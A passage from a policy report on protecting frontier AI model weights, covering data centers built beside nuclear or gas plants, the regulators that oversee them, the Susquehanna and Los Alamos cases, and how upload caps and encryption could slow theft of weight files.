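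Inspectors would also be a new kind of insider. They would know where a site was weak and might visit every major AI company in the country, which would make them attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service. They should go through the same screening as the staff who handle the weights, and work with an escort. They can check the locks, alarms and access records without opening the weights file, so they don't need to copy it.

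## What new dangers arise when a data center is built beside a power plant?

A data center beside a nuclear plant could disturb the reactor by suddenly using much less power, and it brings people, vehicles and computer links close to a heavily guarded site. The plant, in turn, may attract attackers, and an accident there could force everyone nearby to evacuate. Most of these concerns come from analysis; the recorded events are sudden changes in power demand, and the published accounts don't link any of them to a nuclear plant.

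### Three ways to connect them

Colocation has no strict definition, but Stauff, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis of Nuclear-Powered Data Center Scenarios*, count a data center as colocated if it is within 5 miles of the reactor site. They take this distance from EPRI's *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide by the electricity industry's research organization. There are three main arrangements:

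- Direct connection: The data center takes power from the plant before it reaches the meter that measures supply to the grid. The plant usually keeps its grid connection and sells the rest of its output.
- Grid connection next door: The plant and the data center connect to the grid separately. The data center can buy the plant's power by contract, but electrically it is an ordinary large customer.
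- New reactor: A company builds one or more reactors for the data center. Oracle, for example, has announced a gigawatt-scale data center with three small reactors, according to Sokol and George (2025), in *The Data Center—Nuke Nexus*.

A new reactor could use either kind of connection. In theory it could also supply only the data center, with no grid connection. Stauff and colleagues know of no civilian example in the US, and the NRC would first have to change its rules, which require existing reactor designs to have at least two independent connections to the grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling systems need a dependable supply of power from outside.

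A company can buy nuclear power without building its data center beside the plant. Microsoft, for example, agreed to buy the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, but the power will reach its data centers through the regional grid.

### Susquehanna

The main US example is the 2.5-gigawatt Susquehanna plant in northeastern Pennsylvania. Its owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus there, and Amazon agreed in March 2024 to buy the campus for $650 million. *Navigating Integration*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory study by Talbot, Bryan and colleagues, puts the campus at 1,200 acres.

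The data center had a base demand of 48 megawatts, and Talen planned to increase the supply by 120 megawatts a year, up to 980. Federal energy regulators rejected an agreement that would have allowed 480 megawatts through the direct connection, which left the limit at 300. In 2025 Talen agreed to supply Amazon with 1.9 gigawatts, and the two companies planned to move the campus to an ordinary grid connection.

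The 980-megawatt campus would have been about as large as Colossus 2, the biggest AI data center operating in September 2026, which had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2's total demand is higher because IT power excludes cooling. A single data center of this size could use nearly all the output of a typical large reactor, which is about 1 gigawatt.

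Published accounts place the Susquehanna campus either on the plant's grounds or next to them, but don't give its position relative to the plant's nested security areas. It is very unlikely to be inside the protected area, because everyone who worked there would have to pass the plant's screening. It could be in the owner-controlled area or just beyond it. Amazon's purchase suggests that it is just beyond, but a licensee can also control land it doesn't own.

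Every reactor also has an exclusion area, which is large enough that people just outside it would not receive an excessive radiation dose in an assumed accident. The licensee must have authority over everything that happens inside this area, including the removal of people and property. The NRC allows unrelated activities there, under limits, if they create no significant hazard to the public. EPRI recommends keeping a data center outside the area, since the licensee would otherwise have some control over its operations. An AI company should want the same, because a company that restricts access to its model weights should not let a neighboring company order its staff out.

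Sokol and George conclude from Susquehanna that a developer needs only the local township's zoning permission to build next to a plant. That may be true of the buildings, but the licensee must still keep the plant safe and secure.

### When the data center stops drawing power

Data centers protect their equipment by switching to batteries and generators when the grid voltage dips, sometimes only slightly. The power system then suddenly loses a very large load.

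If the plant supplies the data center directly, the rest of the grid may not absorb a drop in the data center's demand, and EPRI warns that the plant could shut down automatically. How much load a reactor can lose without shutting down depends on its design. EPRI cites training material from the reactor maker Westinghouse in which losing more than half the load causes a shutdown, but EPRI expects newer water-cooled designs to cope with a complete loss. Engineers design plants for a limited number of such shutdowns over their lives, and each one adds some risk and takes power away from the grid.

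The plant can't adjust its output as fast as the data center's demand can change. Existing reactors can often change their output by only about 5 percent a minute, according to Talbot and colleagues. For a 1-gigawatt reactor, that is 50 megawatts a minute, so the reactor would need two minutes to match a 100-megawatt drop in demand. A plant with a grid connection can try to send the surplus to the grid, which is a strong reason to keep the connection.

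A sudden drop in data center demand is the danger with the best evidence from real events. Talbot and colleagues describe several cases in which demand fell by more than 100 megawatts in a short time. They also cite more than 30 near misses in Texas since 2020 in which large customers disconnected from the grid. In one of them, nearly 400 cryptocurrency mines, data centers, and oil and gas facilities disconnected without warning, and 112 megawatts of generation had to shut down.

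The events show that data centers do behave this way, but not how an adjacent reactor would respond. A direct connection might even help sometimes. EPRI notes that if a plant loses its grid customers, a large data center could keep the reactor running because some demand would remain.

### Shared equipment and computer links

A plant and a data center can save money by sharing a substation, but a fault there could then affect both. They might also share cooling towers, or the plant might supply steam to run the data center's cooling. A problem at either site could spread to the other through any of these connections.

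*A Conceptual Risk Assessment Framework for Nuclear Power Plants* (Marchetti and Groth, 2026) proposes a way to measure the added danger. Analysts would list the failures and cyberattacks at the data center, or in its connection to the plant, that could disturb the reactor. They would use a network of linked probabilities to estimate how likely each one is to lead to core damage. Comparing the result with that for the same plant without a data center would show how much risk the data center adds. The model has no numbers in it yet, so it can't show whether the added risk is large or tiny.

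Talbot and colleagues warn that direct computer links between the data center and the power plant can give attackers more ways into each. They recommend separating the networks, checking every path by which data passes between the two organizations, and sharing information about threats.

In an opinion article, *The Co-location Quandary*, Mahdi (2026) asks whether a reactor would have to shut down if ransomware infected the data center next door. He compares this with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The attackers reached only its business computers, but the company shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading. Mahdi fears that a plant operator would also have to shut down if it couldn't prove that the plant's network was separate from the data center's.

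The comparison with Colonial is useful but imperfect. Colonial owned both the business computers and the pipeline, while a data center and a reactor usually have different owners and less reason to share a network. US nuclear plants must also follow the NRC's cybersecurity rule. Mahdi's remedy is still sensible. The technology company would pay for the separation and prove, before it connects, that a breach of its computers would not force the reactor to shut down.

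### Construction, roads and sight lines

A data center may be under construction for much of its life. Companies often add buildings in phases and replace computing equipment every three to six years, while the reactor next door may run for 60 to 80 years. The plant would therefore have construction traffic, deliveries and changing crews of contractors nearby for decades.

EPRI advises treating nearby construction as a possible hazard to the plant. The plant's safety assessment may also need to cover the data center's fuel tanks, gas lines and hydrogen equipment. Smoke from a large fire, or exhaust from generators that run for a long time, could affect people in the reactor's control room. Engineers know how to assess these ordinary industrial dangers.

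The effects on guards have received less attention. EPRI notes that data centers are becoming taller and more sprawling, but discusses only the visual impact. A plant's defense depends on noticing people who approach and on responders arriving in time, and new buildings and busier roads could hinder both. This is an inference, and no published event shows it happening at a colocated site. Planners can address much of the risk by keeping buildings well back from the plant and giving construction traffic its own road.

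### The duty to check for conflicts

The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), section 73.58 of its regulations, requires a licensee to assess and manage any harm a change to the plant's layout, operating conditions or security could do to safety, security or the emergency plan before making that change. The rule covers both planned changes and unplanned work, including maintenance, new procedures, access restrictions and new guard assignments. If the licensee finds a possible conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take measures to compensate.

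The rule exists because safety and security can conflict. For example, a locked door keeps intruders out but may delay an operator in an emergency.

A licensee would clearly have to make this assessment before it built a substation for a data center or moved the plant's access road. The rule is less clear about construction on the neighbor's land. It binds only the licensee and doesn't mention neighbors, so it doesn't require a data center company to announce its plans. The contract for the land or the power could require the company to give notice before it puts up a building or changes a road.

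Reactors built for data centers would have the same duty once they were operating. Syfert's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* reproduces a newer version of the rule, which also covers plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's new route for advanced reactors.

### What the data center risks

Building a data center beside a nuclear plant could expose each to attacks meant for the other. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a strike on Amazon in Bahrain and called it retaliation for an attack on an Iranian nuclear plant. This shows that both kinds of facility can be targets in the same war, but it is not evidence about colocation, because the two sites were in different countries.

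An emergency at the reactor could also force the data center's staff to evacuate. The emergency planning zone around a large reactor generally extends about 10 miles, and the plant must have plans to shelter or evacuate the people inside it. A data center within 5 miles is therefore always in the zone. For new small reactors, the zone might extend only about 2 miles or end at the site boundary, and EPRI suggests placing the data center outside the zone where possible.

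EPRI doesn't regard a location inside the zone as much of a problem, but I think it matters more for a training site than for an ordinary data center. An evacuation could make it impossible to keep two people in each Red Zone and answer alarms within minutes, as the SL5 draft would require. The company would need to decide in advance how to secure the weights before everyone left and who could authorize people to return.

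Relying on one plant for power is also risky. Existing US reactors produce about 92 percent of their maximum possible output, so on average they lose the equivalent of 29 days of full-power output a year, partly for refueling and maintenance. The strictest common reliability standard for data centers allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. A data center therefore needs the grid, its own generators or several reactors. Extra reactors on the same site help when one breaks down, but not when an emergency closes the whole site.

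For a training run, though, a power failure would mainly cost time, provided that a recent checkpoint and the machines survived.

### Do the plant's guards protect the data center?

The way nuclear security works gives an AI company little reason to count on protection from the armed guards at a neighboring power plant. None of these studies tests whether a data center would benefit from them.

The nuclear plant's guards are there to prevent radiological sabotage, so the licensee positions them to protect the plant's target sets, which don't include the data center. If guards left their positions to defend the data center, the reactor would be less protected, so the licensee has good reason to tell them to stay. The data center would also almost certainly be outside the protected area.

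EPRI points out that the two facilities also guard against different losses. An armed guard at the reactor can't notice an employee of the AI company copying model weights.

A data center could still benefit in some ways from being beside a plant. Cameras and patrols may spot strangers on the shared approach roads, and the local police already plan for an emergency at the plant. Armed guards could also discourage thieves and vandals. But the company can't enforce any of this without a contract. These benefits also might not last, because *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in June, would let some plants rely on responders from outside the site.

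The company could pay the licensee for a separate team to guard the data center. That might work well, but the company could hire a similar team anywhere else.

### How far apart should they be?

When a new reactor is built near a data center, EPRI highly recommends leaving room for security areas and physical buffer zones to keep data center operations separate from the plant's security. It also recommends keeping the two facilities' computer systems separate. Talbot and colleagues also see the large areas of open land around nuclear plants as an advantage, but mainly because they keep noise away from homes.

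None of this advice sets a fixed security distance. The 5-mile limit is based on the cost of power lines, and the exclusion area is based on radiation. A data center 3 miles away could still have a direct connection while avoiding most of the problems with guards, roads and construction. It would need a longer power line, which costs more and is harder to watch. I would accept that for a frontier training site, since the company gains little security from being next to the plant's fence.

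The laboratories' newer guidance gives physical security little prominence. *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers, has chapters on the grid, power systems beyond the grid, the organizations involved and the path to a nuclear project, but none on guarding the data center and the power plant.

### Gas plants

Building beside a gas plant avoids the nuclear problems, since there is no reactor core to damage, no exclusion area and no evacuation zone for radiation. But a gas plant also has no NRC-required guards whose protection a data center might hope to share. Fire, explosion, sudden drops in demand, shared electrical equipment and computer links are still dangers. A gas plant also usually depends on a pipeline for fuel, while a nuclear plant typically has enough on site for 18 to 24 months.

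Industry has experience with similar arrangements. Stauff and colleagues give the example of the Baytown Energy Center in Texas, a gas plant that supplies electricity and steam to the industrial park beside it, though they don't mention a data center there.

Some sites may start with gas and switch to nuclear power later. The reactor developer Oklo has a partner that would supply data centers with gas generators until Oklo's reactors are ready. A data center could then open with ordinary security years before a reactor is built beside it. EPRI warns that assessing planned expansion late can add delay and cost, so a company that expects to switch should set aside land for the buffer zones before it builds the data center.

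## Who oversees a data center beside a power plant or on federal land?

Several authorities share control over a data center beside a power plant, but none has a duty to judge how well the company protects its model weights. The NRC regulates the reactor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, and states and towns decide most questions about land use and retail power supply. On federal land, the government is also the landlord, so it could write security terms into the lease.

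### What each authority decides

| Authority | What it controls | What it may ask about the data center |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | The reactor and the licensee's protection of it | Whether it could endanger the reactor |
| FERC | Interstate transmission and wholesale power | How it uses the grid and what it pays |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Reliability standards for the grid | How its demand behaves during a disturbance |
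| State utility commission | Retail supply, and often new power plants | Who may sell it electricity, and who bears the cost |
| Town or county | Land use | Zoning, noise, height and traffic |
| Energy Department or armed forces | Their own land | Whatever they choose to put in the lease |

No agency is responsible for overseeing how a data center protects model weights, so a company can obtain every approval it needs before anyone outside the company asks how it will guard them. Energy regulators have good reason not to take on this job, since FERC's staff know how to divide the cost of a power line but would probably be poor judges of a Red Zone.

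### What the NRC reviews

The NRC's security program applies to licensed nuclear plants. In 2025 it covered plants being decommissioned or preparing to restart as well as operating ones, according to the NRC's *Annual Report for Calendar Year 2025*. The security rules that the agency added for advanced reactors in March 2026 also apply to the licensee, and they concern radiological sabotage, according to the title and opening of eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

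The NRC considers a nuclear plant's neighbors if they could affect the plant. Before the agency approves a site for a new reactor, the applicant must assess hazards from nearby facilities and show that the site allows an adequate security plan. At an existing plant, the licensee usually makes the first assessment.

A direct connection to a data center changes the plant's electrical equipment, so the licensee has to assess it under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. This section lets a licensee change its plant without asking the NRC first, unless the change meets certain criteria, such as more than minimally increasing the likelihood of an accident. In that case, the licensee needs a licence amendment, which the NRC must review. *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads* (Klein, 2025) lists this assessment among the topics of EPRI's research on direct connections, along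 with sudden loss of demand and the plant's own supply of offsite power.

Similarly, a licensee can change its security plan without prior approval if it concludes that the change doesn't make the plan less effective. NRC inspectors have checked such changes afterwards. If a new data center led the plant to move a patrol or a gate, the NRC might learn about it only after the licensee had acted.

### How the NRC treated Susquehanna's neighbor

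In 2022, the Susquehanna plant's parent companies were in bankruptcy and needed the NRC's approval for a change of ownership. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* mentions the data center at Susquehanna in its review of the plant's finances. A bitcoin-mining tenant there was to receive 100 megawatts at a fixed price, and the applicants cited this as income in addition to their ordinary sales.

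Eric Epstein, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, saw the same proposed business beside the plant as a risk. In a petition published by Three Mile Island Alert, he called the restructuring "a crap shoot" based on that business. In March 2023, the NRC denied his request for a hearing.

The staff researched the investment funds that would own the plant's new parent company and found no sign that a foreign interest would control the licence. The Atomic Energy Act requires this check for a reactor's owners but not for a tenant next door. An AI company could therefore operate beside a nuclear plant without anyone examining the company's investors.

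This review covered ownership and finances, so it is weak evidence of what the NRC would do if a data center clearly threatened the reactor. But it shows that the agency can know about a neighboring data center, and even rely on its payments in a review, without having a reason to ask who guards it.

The licensee's routine reports to the NRC are similarly narrow. *2023 Annual Environmental Operating Report (Nonradiological)* (Ervin, 2024) lists changes that the Susquehanna licensee screened for environmental effects, including tree removals, a sewer repair and a new air-conditioning chiller. The licensee concluded that none needed prior notice to the NRC. The data center isn't on the list, probably because another company was building it.

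Ervin also reports that the licensee transferred many parcels of land around the plant to other Talen companies in 2021. One contained an archaeological site that the licensee had promised to protect. Pennsylvania's historical commission said the new owner inherited this duty, whether or not it had a federal licence. The law can thus attach a duty of protection to land, but nobody has attached one to model weights.

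### The agreement that FERC rejected

FERC became involved in June 2024, when PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., filed the agreement to send the campus more power directly from the plant. The owners of the region's largest utilities protested, with support from Pennsylvania's utility commission, according to Inside Energy & Environment (2024).

The dispute was about who pays for the grid. Two of the protesting companies, AEP and Exelon, calculated that the deal could shift $140 million in transmission costs to other customers. Michael Kormos, a former PJM executive, replied that this was only the revenue the utilities would have received if the data center had used the grid. He argued that the data center could not take service from the grid under the deal, so there were no costs to shift, Utility Dive reported. The central question was whether a customer benefits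 from the grid when all its power comes from a plant that depends on the grid.

FERC rejected the agreement on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not justified its departures from the standard agreement, which left the broader question open. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) expected the order to prompt more filings from companies seeking clarity. FERC later refused to reconsider, according to NucNet's *Company wants 1,000 MW of supply from Susquehanna reactors for data centre*.

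Under Talen and Amazon's new agreement of June 2025, PPL, the local utility, would deliver the power over the grid. This largely removed the reason for the dispute, because the data center would pay for transmission like other large customers. It also gave the state a larger role, since Pennsylvania regulates PPL's retail service. The campus stayed where it was, so the agreement did not change the roads, buildings or people near the plant.

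### The December 2025 order

The Susquehanna case led FERC to examine colocation across the PJM region, and the amount of power that proposed projects would need gave it reason to hurry. In late 2024, PJM said that colocated projects with a total demand of nearly 8.5 gigawatts had asked it for studies, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. That is more than three times Susquehanna's output. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) cites projections that data centers will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028.

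On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they didn't make clear what colocated customers would pay or which terms would apply. The vote was 5–0, according to Akerman's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*. The FERC fact sheet lists four kinds of transmission service from which the customer responsible for a colocated data center must choose:

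- **Network service:** PJM plans the grid to serve the customer's whole demand.
- **Interim service:** A customer waiting for network service can use the grid until the necessary upgrades are complete, but PJM may interrupt the supply.
- **Firm contract demand:** The customer reserves a fixed amount of grid service.
- **Non-firm contract demand:** The customer contracts for a fixed amount, but PJM may interrupt it.

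FERC declined to decide who has jurisdiction over connecting the data center itself when it is a retail customer, so states could claim jurisdiction and companies could dispute it.

FERC's order required PJM to file its first changes in January 2026. FERC also opened a written hearing on the prices and terms of the new services, with final replies due on 17 April, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. The order applies only in PJM's region, but the Energy Department had already directed FERC in October 2025 to consider national rules for connecting large customers, according to Climate Solutions Law.

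### Did security play a part?

FERC's summary of the December order lists cost, clear terms and grid reliability as reasons for it, but not physical security or the protection of model weights. Reliability comes closest to security, but it concerns whether the region has enough power and the system stays stable.

In the 2024 case, Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented partly on national security grounds. He thought the rejection would hold back data centers that the country needed to keep its lead in AI. His argument supports building data centers quickly but doesn't address how to guard them. If he was right about their importance, the case for guarding them well is also stronger.

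The order could still affect security indirectly. A data center that accepts interruptible grid power has to keep its alarms, cameras and locks working, as well as its computers, when that power is interrupted. The NRC requires nuclear plants to have an uninterruptible power supply for the alarm systems around the protected area. FERC's four options include no such requirement for data centers, so the company would have to plan for this itself.

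### Grid reliability rules

The NRC and the energy regulators already coordinate over nuclear plants. A diagram in *NRC/FERC/NERC Interactions, Current Fleet of Operating Reactors, License Renewal, Decommissioning, New Reactors* (Benner, Khanna and Bradford, 2019) places a plant between the NRC's regulations and the reliability standards, with formal agreements linking the agencies. NERC writes the standards, and FERC approves them and oversees their enforcement. One standard requires nuclear operators and transmission companies to agree on how the grid will meet the plant's safety needs.

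Another standard, CIP-014, deals directly with physical attack. A transmission owner must identify substations whose loss could destabilize a large part of the grid, assess the threats to them and write a security plan. An independent party must review the work. The standard exempts facilities inside a nuclear plant's protected area, since the NRC's rules already cover them.

CIP-014 is a useful precedent because it requires an outside review without creating an inspector for every site. But it would do little for a training site. A substation that supplies only one data center may not be important enough to the wider grid to qualify, even if losing it would stop a very expensive training run. The standard also covers only the power equipment, not the computers.

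NERC is paying more attention to data centers, mainly because sudden drops in their demand can cause problems for a reactor. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how grid companies should study and connect large customers. Binding standards for the data centers themselves would be a logical next step. They would probably cover how a site responds to a voltage dip and what it reports to the grid operator. Such standards could make a neighboring reactor safer without affecting the security of the model weights.

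### States and towns

State law can determine whether colocation is possible. Power Magazine's *Nuclear-Powered Data Centers*, a commentary by energy lawyers, explains that some states may restrict direct sales from an independent generator to the final user. A utility that owns a nuclear plant and sells power in its own territory would not face this restriction. State regulators and FERC could still review the effect on rates and reliability.

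A new reactor gives the state a larger role. The state utility commission generally has to certify that the public needs the plant. In September 2023, 11 states still had moratoriums on new nuclear plants, according to EPRI's *A Guide for Co-locating Data Centers with Nuclear Plants* (2025). EPRI also notes that noise rules usually come from state or local governments, and that a data center and a reactor could together exceed a noise limit that each would meet alone.

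A town can refuse a building that is too loud, too tall or in the wrong zone. It might also ask for a fence, but it would be poorly suited to reviewing a detailed security plan. Local planning relies on public hearings and documents, and a company shouldn't describe its alarms and guard posts in those. The NRC can review a plant's security plan in private, but a local council usually lacks both the secure procedures and the experts to do the same.

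### Data centers on federal land

The federal government has more control over data centers on its own land because it can refuse a lease. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, with developers paying for the infrastructure. The order also called for contract terms on cybersecurity, supply chains and physical security, including the security of model weights. This was the closest the government had come to requiring developers to protect weights as a condition of using a site.

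President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits. The new order still offers federal land for data centers, and makes leases on military bases subject to security and force protection considerations. But it has no comparable clause on model weights. The departments can negotiate such terms for each lease, so protection may differ between sites.

Also in July, the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It has sought developers for each site separately, so the projects have not all advanced at the same pace. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases.

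Some of these sites hold nuclear material and have armed guards, but a tenant can't assume that the guards will protect its data center. The Idaho site covers about 890 square miles and Savannah River about 310, so a data center on either one could be miles from the nearest guarded building. The Energy Department's security orders bind the contractors who run its facilities through their contracts, so the orders don't automatically bind a company that leases land for a commercial data center.

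Several sets of rules could apply to such a tenant. The department or the base commander controls who enters the wider site. If the tenant did classified work, federal rules would cover the rooms, computers and staff involved. For ordinary commercial model weights, the lease and any other contract with the government would matter most. A good lease could require the tenant to meet the SL5 draft or a similar standard, give the government a right to inspect, and specify who responds to an intruder.

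The reactor may also have a different regulator on federal land. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to use its own authority to approve private reactors that power AI at its sites. If a reactor there needed no NRC licence, the NRC would no longer oversee the neighboring data center even indirectly. Under the same order, the department must begin designating AI data centers at its sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The term comes from a law about facilities vulnerable to losing their electricity supply, so the designation is not necessarily a promise of protection.

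Data centers will probably be built on some of this land before the reactors are. Stauff, in *How can nuclear energy support the rising energy demand from data centers?*, expects new reactors to add capacity in the 2030s. The government would therefore do well to settle the security terms in the first lease, while it can still refuse to sign. It will have much less influence over a tenant that has already spent billions of dollars on the site.

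### A commercial model at Los Alamos

The closest existing case of an AI model under nuclear-site protection is at Los Alamos, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. This requires a copy of the model weights at the laboratory. When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the arrangement in January 2025, they said researchers from the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would also use Venado. The supercomputer was due to move to a classified network later that year.

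A classified network at a weapons laboratory would give the weights several protections that a private company can't easily provide. The government vets the staff who use the network, separates it from the internet and sets the rules for the building. CSIS doesn't describe how Los Alamos protects the files themselves, so the case is better evidence that such an arrangement is possible than that it keeps the weights secure.

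CSIS is more worried about the computers around the classified systems. Research data, AI training tools and cloud services for working with outside partners are often in less restricted areas. A spy who only wanted a company's AI secrets might break into these systems and also learn something about nuclear work. The Energy Department is encouraging more of this cooperation, and Congress has provided $150 million through 2026 for AI projects between its laboratories and industry. CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone joining the planned data-sharing network, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

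The arrangement could also change how the government reacts to a theft. CSIS argues that officials might mistake an attempt to steal commercial AI secrets for spying on nuclear weapons, and respond much more strongly. This might deter some thieves, though probably less than CSIS suggests, because a good intelligence service expects not to be caught. It could also turn an ordinary case of espionage into a dangerous confrontation.

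The Energy Department both owns Los Alamos and sets its security rules, so the site doesn't have the divided authority that leaves a gap elsewhere. The department didn't need a new AI law to require protection for the copy of the weights on Venado. But this arrangement gives it authority over that copy only, not general power over the commercial data centers where OpenAI trains its models and serves its other customers.

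## Does protection built for nuclear material suit a file that can be copied?

Protection built for nuclear material only partly suits model weights. A careful count can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An AI company can narrow this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the building, but the limit makes some kinds of training harder and can't stop researchers from revealing what they know.

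### How nuclear accounting works

Nuclear licensees keep accounts of their material much as a shop does of its stock. The book inventory is the amount that should be on site, and staff regularly measure what is actually there. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* calls the gap between them the inventory difference:

Inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

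Suppose a factory starts with 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235, receives 20 and ships 15. Its recorded inventory is then 105 kilograms. If staff measure 104.6, the inventory difference is 0.4 kilograms, and some material may be missing.

DOE's *Material Unaccounted For* explains that a store of sealed items should always have a difference of zero. A plant that processes powder or liquid will normally have some difference, because measurements are inexact and material collects in the equipment, so the licensee calculates how large an error to expect. At a Category I factory, a difference needs investigation if it is at least three times the standard error and at least 300 grams of highly enriched uranium-235, or 200 grams of plutonium. If the standard error in the example were 100 grams, the missing 400 grams would exceed both limits.

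These limits are strict compared with the amounts that put a site in the top category, which the NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) set at 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. If a major difference remains unexplained after a thorough investigation, the plant must shut down, clean out its equipment and measure everything again.

The accounts can still miss a theft. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero doesn't prove nothing is gone, since measurement errors can hide a loss. The accounts can also be slow to reveal a loss. At Thorp, a British plant that reprocessed used fuel, a broken pipe leaked 83,000 liters of highly radioactive liquid unnoticed into a sealed room over several months. Accounting calculations revealed the problem in April 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. A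 DOE bulletin says a difference had gone slightly outside the normal range the previous summer, but the staff responsible were not concerned.

British inspectors now examine how nuclear operators respond to inventory differences. In ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 53950* (2026), the inspector sought assurance that the company was evaluating these differences properly and had arrangements to investigate significant ones.

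### Why copying doesn't show up in the accounts

If a company has one authorized copy of its weights and somebody makes another, the company still has its authorized copy, so the inventory difference is zero before and after the theft. Counting its own property cannot reveal a copy that somebody else holds. The company should still count its storage drives, because a count would show whether one is missing.

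Recovery is also harder to confirm for a file than for nuclear material, because police who seize a stolen file can't show that it was the only copy. When Russian police found Leonid Smirnov's stolen uranium, they could weigh it and compare the amount with what he said he had taken.

The closest thing AI has to nuclear accounting is tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. It also describes "compute accounting", in which the data center records what its chips have been doing. If inspectors can confirm enough of the record, the remaining chip-hours are too few for a secret training run. This works because chips are physical objects and each can run for only so many hours a day. But these methods check compliance with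 a treaty, and a site with perfect chip accounts could still have its weights stolen.

### Making a file behave more like an object

A company can't count stolen copies, but it can make the weights slow and difficult to copy out of a site. To do this, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave of weights in one building and allow no direct network link between enclaves. Data would stay encrypted except inside the AI chips, which should detect tampering and might respond by erasing what they hold. Commercial chips don't yet meet all of these requirements.

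Encryption helps because a stolen drive is useless without the key. But the key is tiny compared with the weights, so the file's size no longer helps the defender. The draft therefore requires the keys to be stored in dedicated hardware.

The most important measure is a cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware would enforce the cap, so it would still work if an attacker had taken control of the software. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a terabyte is a reasonable example. Sending a terabyte would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, compared with a little over two hours on an ordinary gigabit connection.

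Greenblatt suggested in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that a company might limit total uploads so tightly that nobody could get the weights out, even with full control of the servers that run the model. Anthropic was already limiting outbound traffic in May 2025, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which suggests they weren't yet low enough. The company also said that setting limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems. That knowledge is probably the nearest equivalent to a nuclear plant's records of its material, because a company that knows how much data should leave can investigate when more does.

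A cap on outbound data speed delays a theft but doesn't prevent it. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes the cap as a way to gain time for detection, which is also the purpose of a barrier at a nuclear plant. The IAEA uses a related concept, "detection time", for the longest period that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. An AI company could set itself a similar target. If copying the weights would take 93 days, a monthly review of outbound data should catch the theft before it is complete, but a yearly review might not. Because a state may be able to spend years on one operation, the company has good reason to set the cap lower and review the traffic more often.

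The cap also works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. At one megabit per second, a site could send about 20,000 words of plain English every second, which is plenty for a research team. A public service that sent each user ten words a second would reach the limit at about 2,000 simultaneous users.

Compression would help, because text shrinks much more easily than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests going further by having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply for the user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a response leaves the enclave. They haven't set a number for the cap, which they say should depend on the model's size and on the attacker. Leaving the number open is reasonable in a first draft, but it will determine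 whether a company can serve customers from an SL5 site or only do research there.

### The cost to training across several sites

The cap that slows a thief also slows a company that wants to train one model in several buildings. In ordinary training, each building would have to send the others its updates to the weights, and a full set of updates is roughly as large as the weights. For a one-terabyte model, one exchange over the capped line would take about three months.

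Some training methods exchange corrections much less often. MIRI describes DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately and might synchronize only once every 100 steps. Under a one-megabit cap, each synchronization would still take months.

The draft's alternative is to carry the data on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues describe a form of training in which the sites exchange corrections by drive once a day. A courier carrying one terabyte a day would match a continuous connection of about 93 megabits per second, which is far faster than the capped line. Staff can also seal, count and escort a drive, so nuclear practice suits drives better than networks. But daily exchanges would be very slow compared with the constant traffic inside a cluster. The draft lists this among its main open questions, along with whether any long-distance connection can be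 secure enough against a leading state.

### What walls can't hold

A thief who can't get the weights may still learn how the company made them. The "algorithmic insights" that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied include model designs, ways of selecting training data, and techniques for getting better answers from a finished model. The same insight may exist in code on a laptop, in a design document and in several people's memories, so no single enclosure can hold it.

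Size offers little protection either. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was one of the most valuable insights in the history of AI. Its central idea is short enough to explain in a conversation, so a cap on the data leaving a site would not have contained it.

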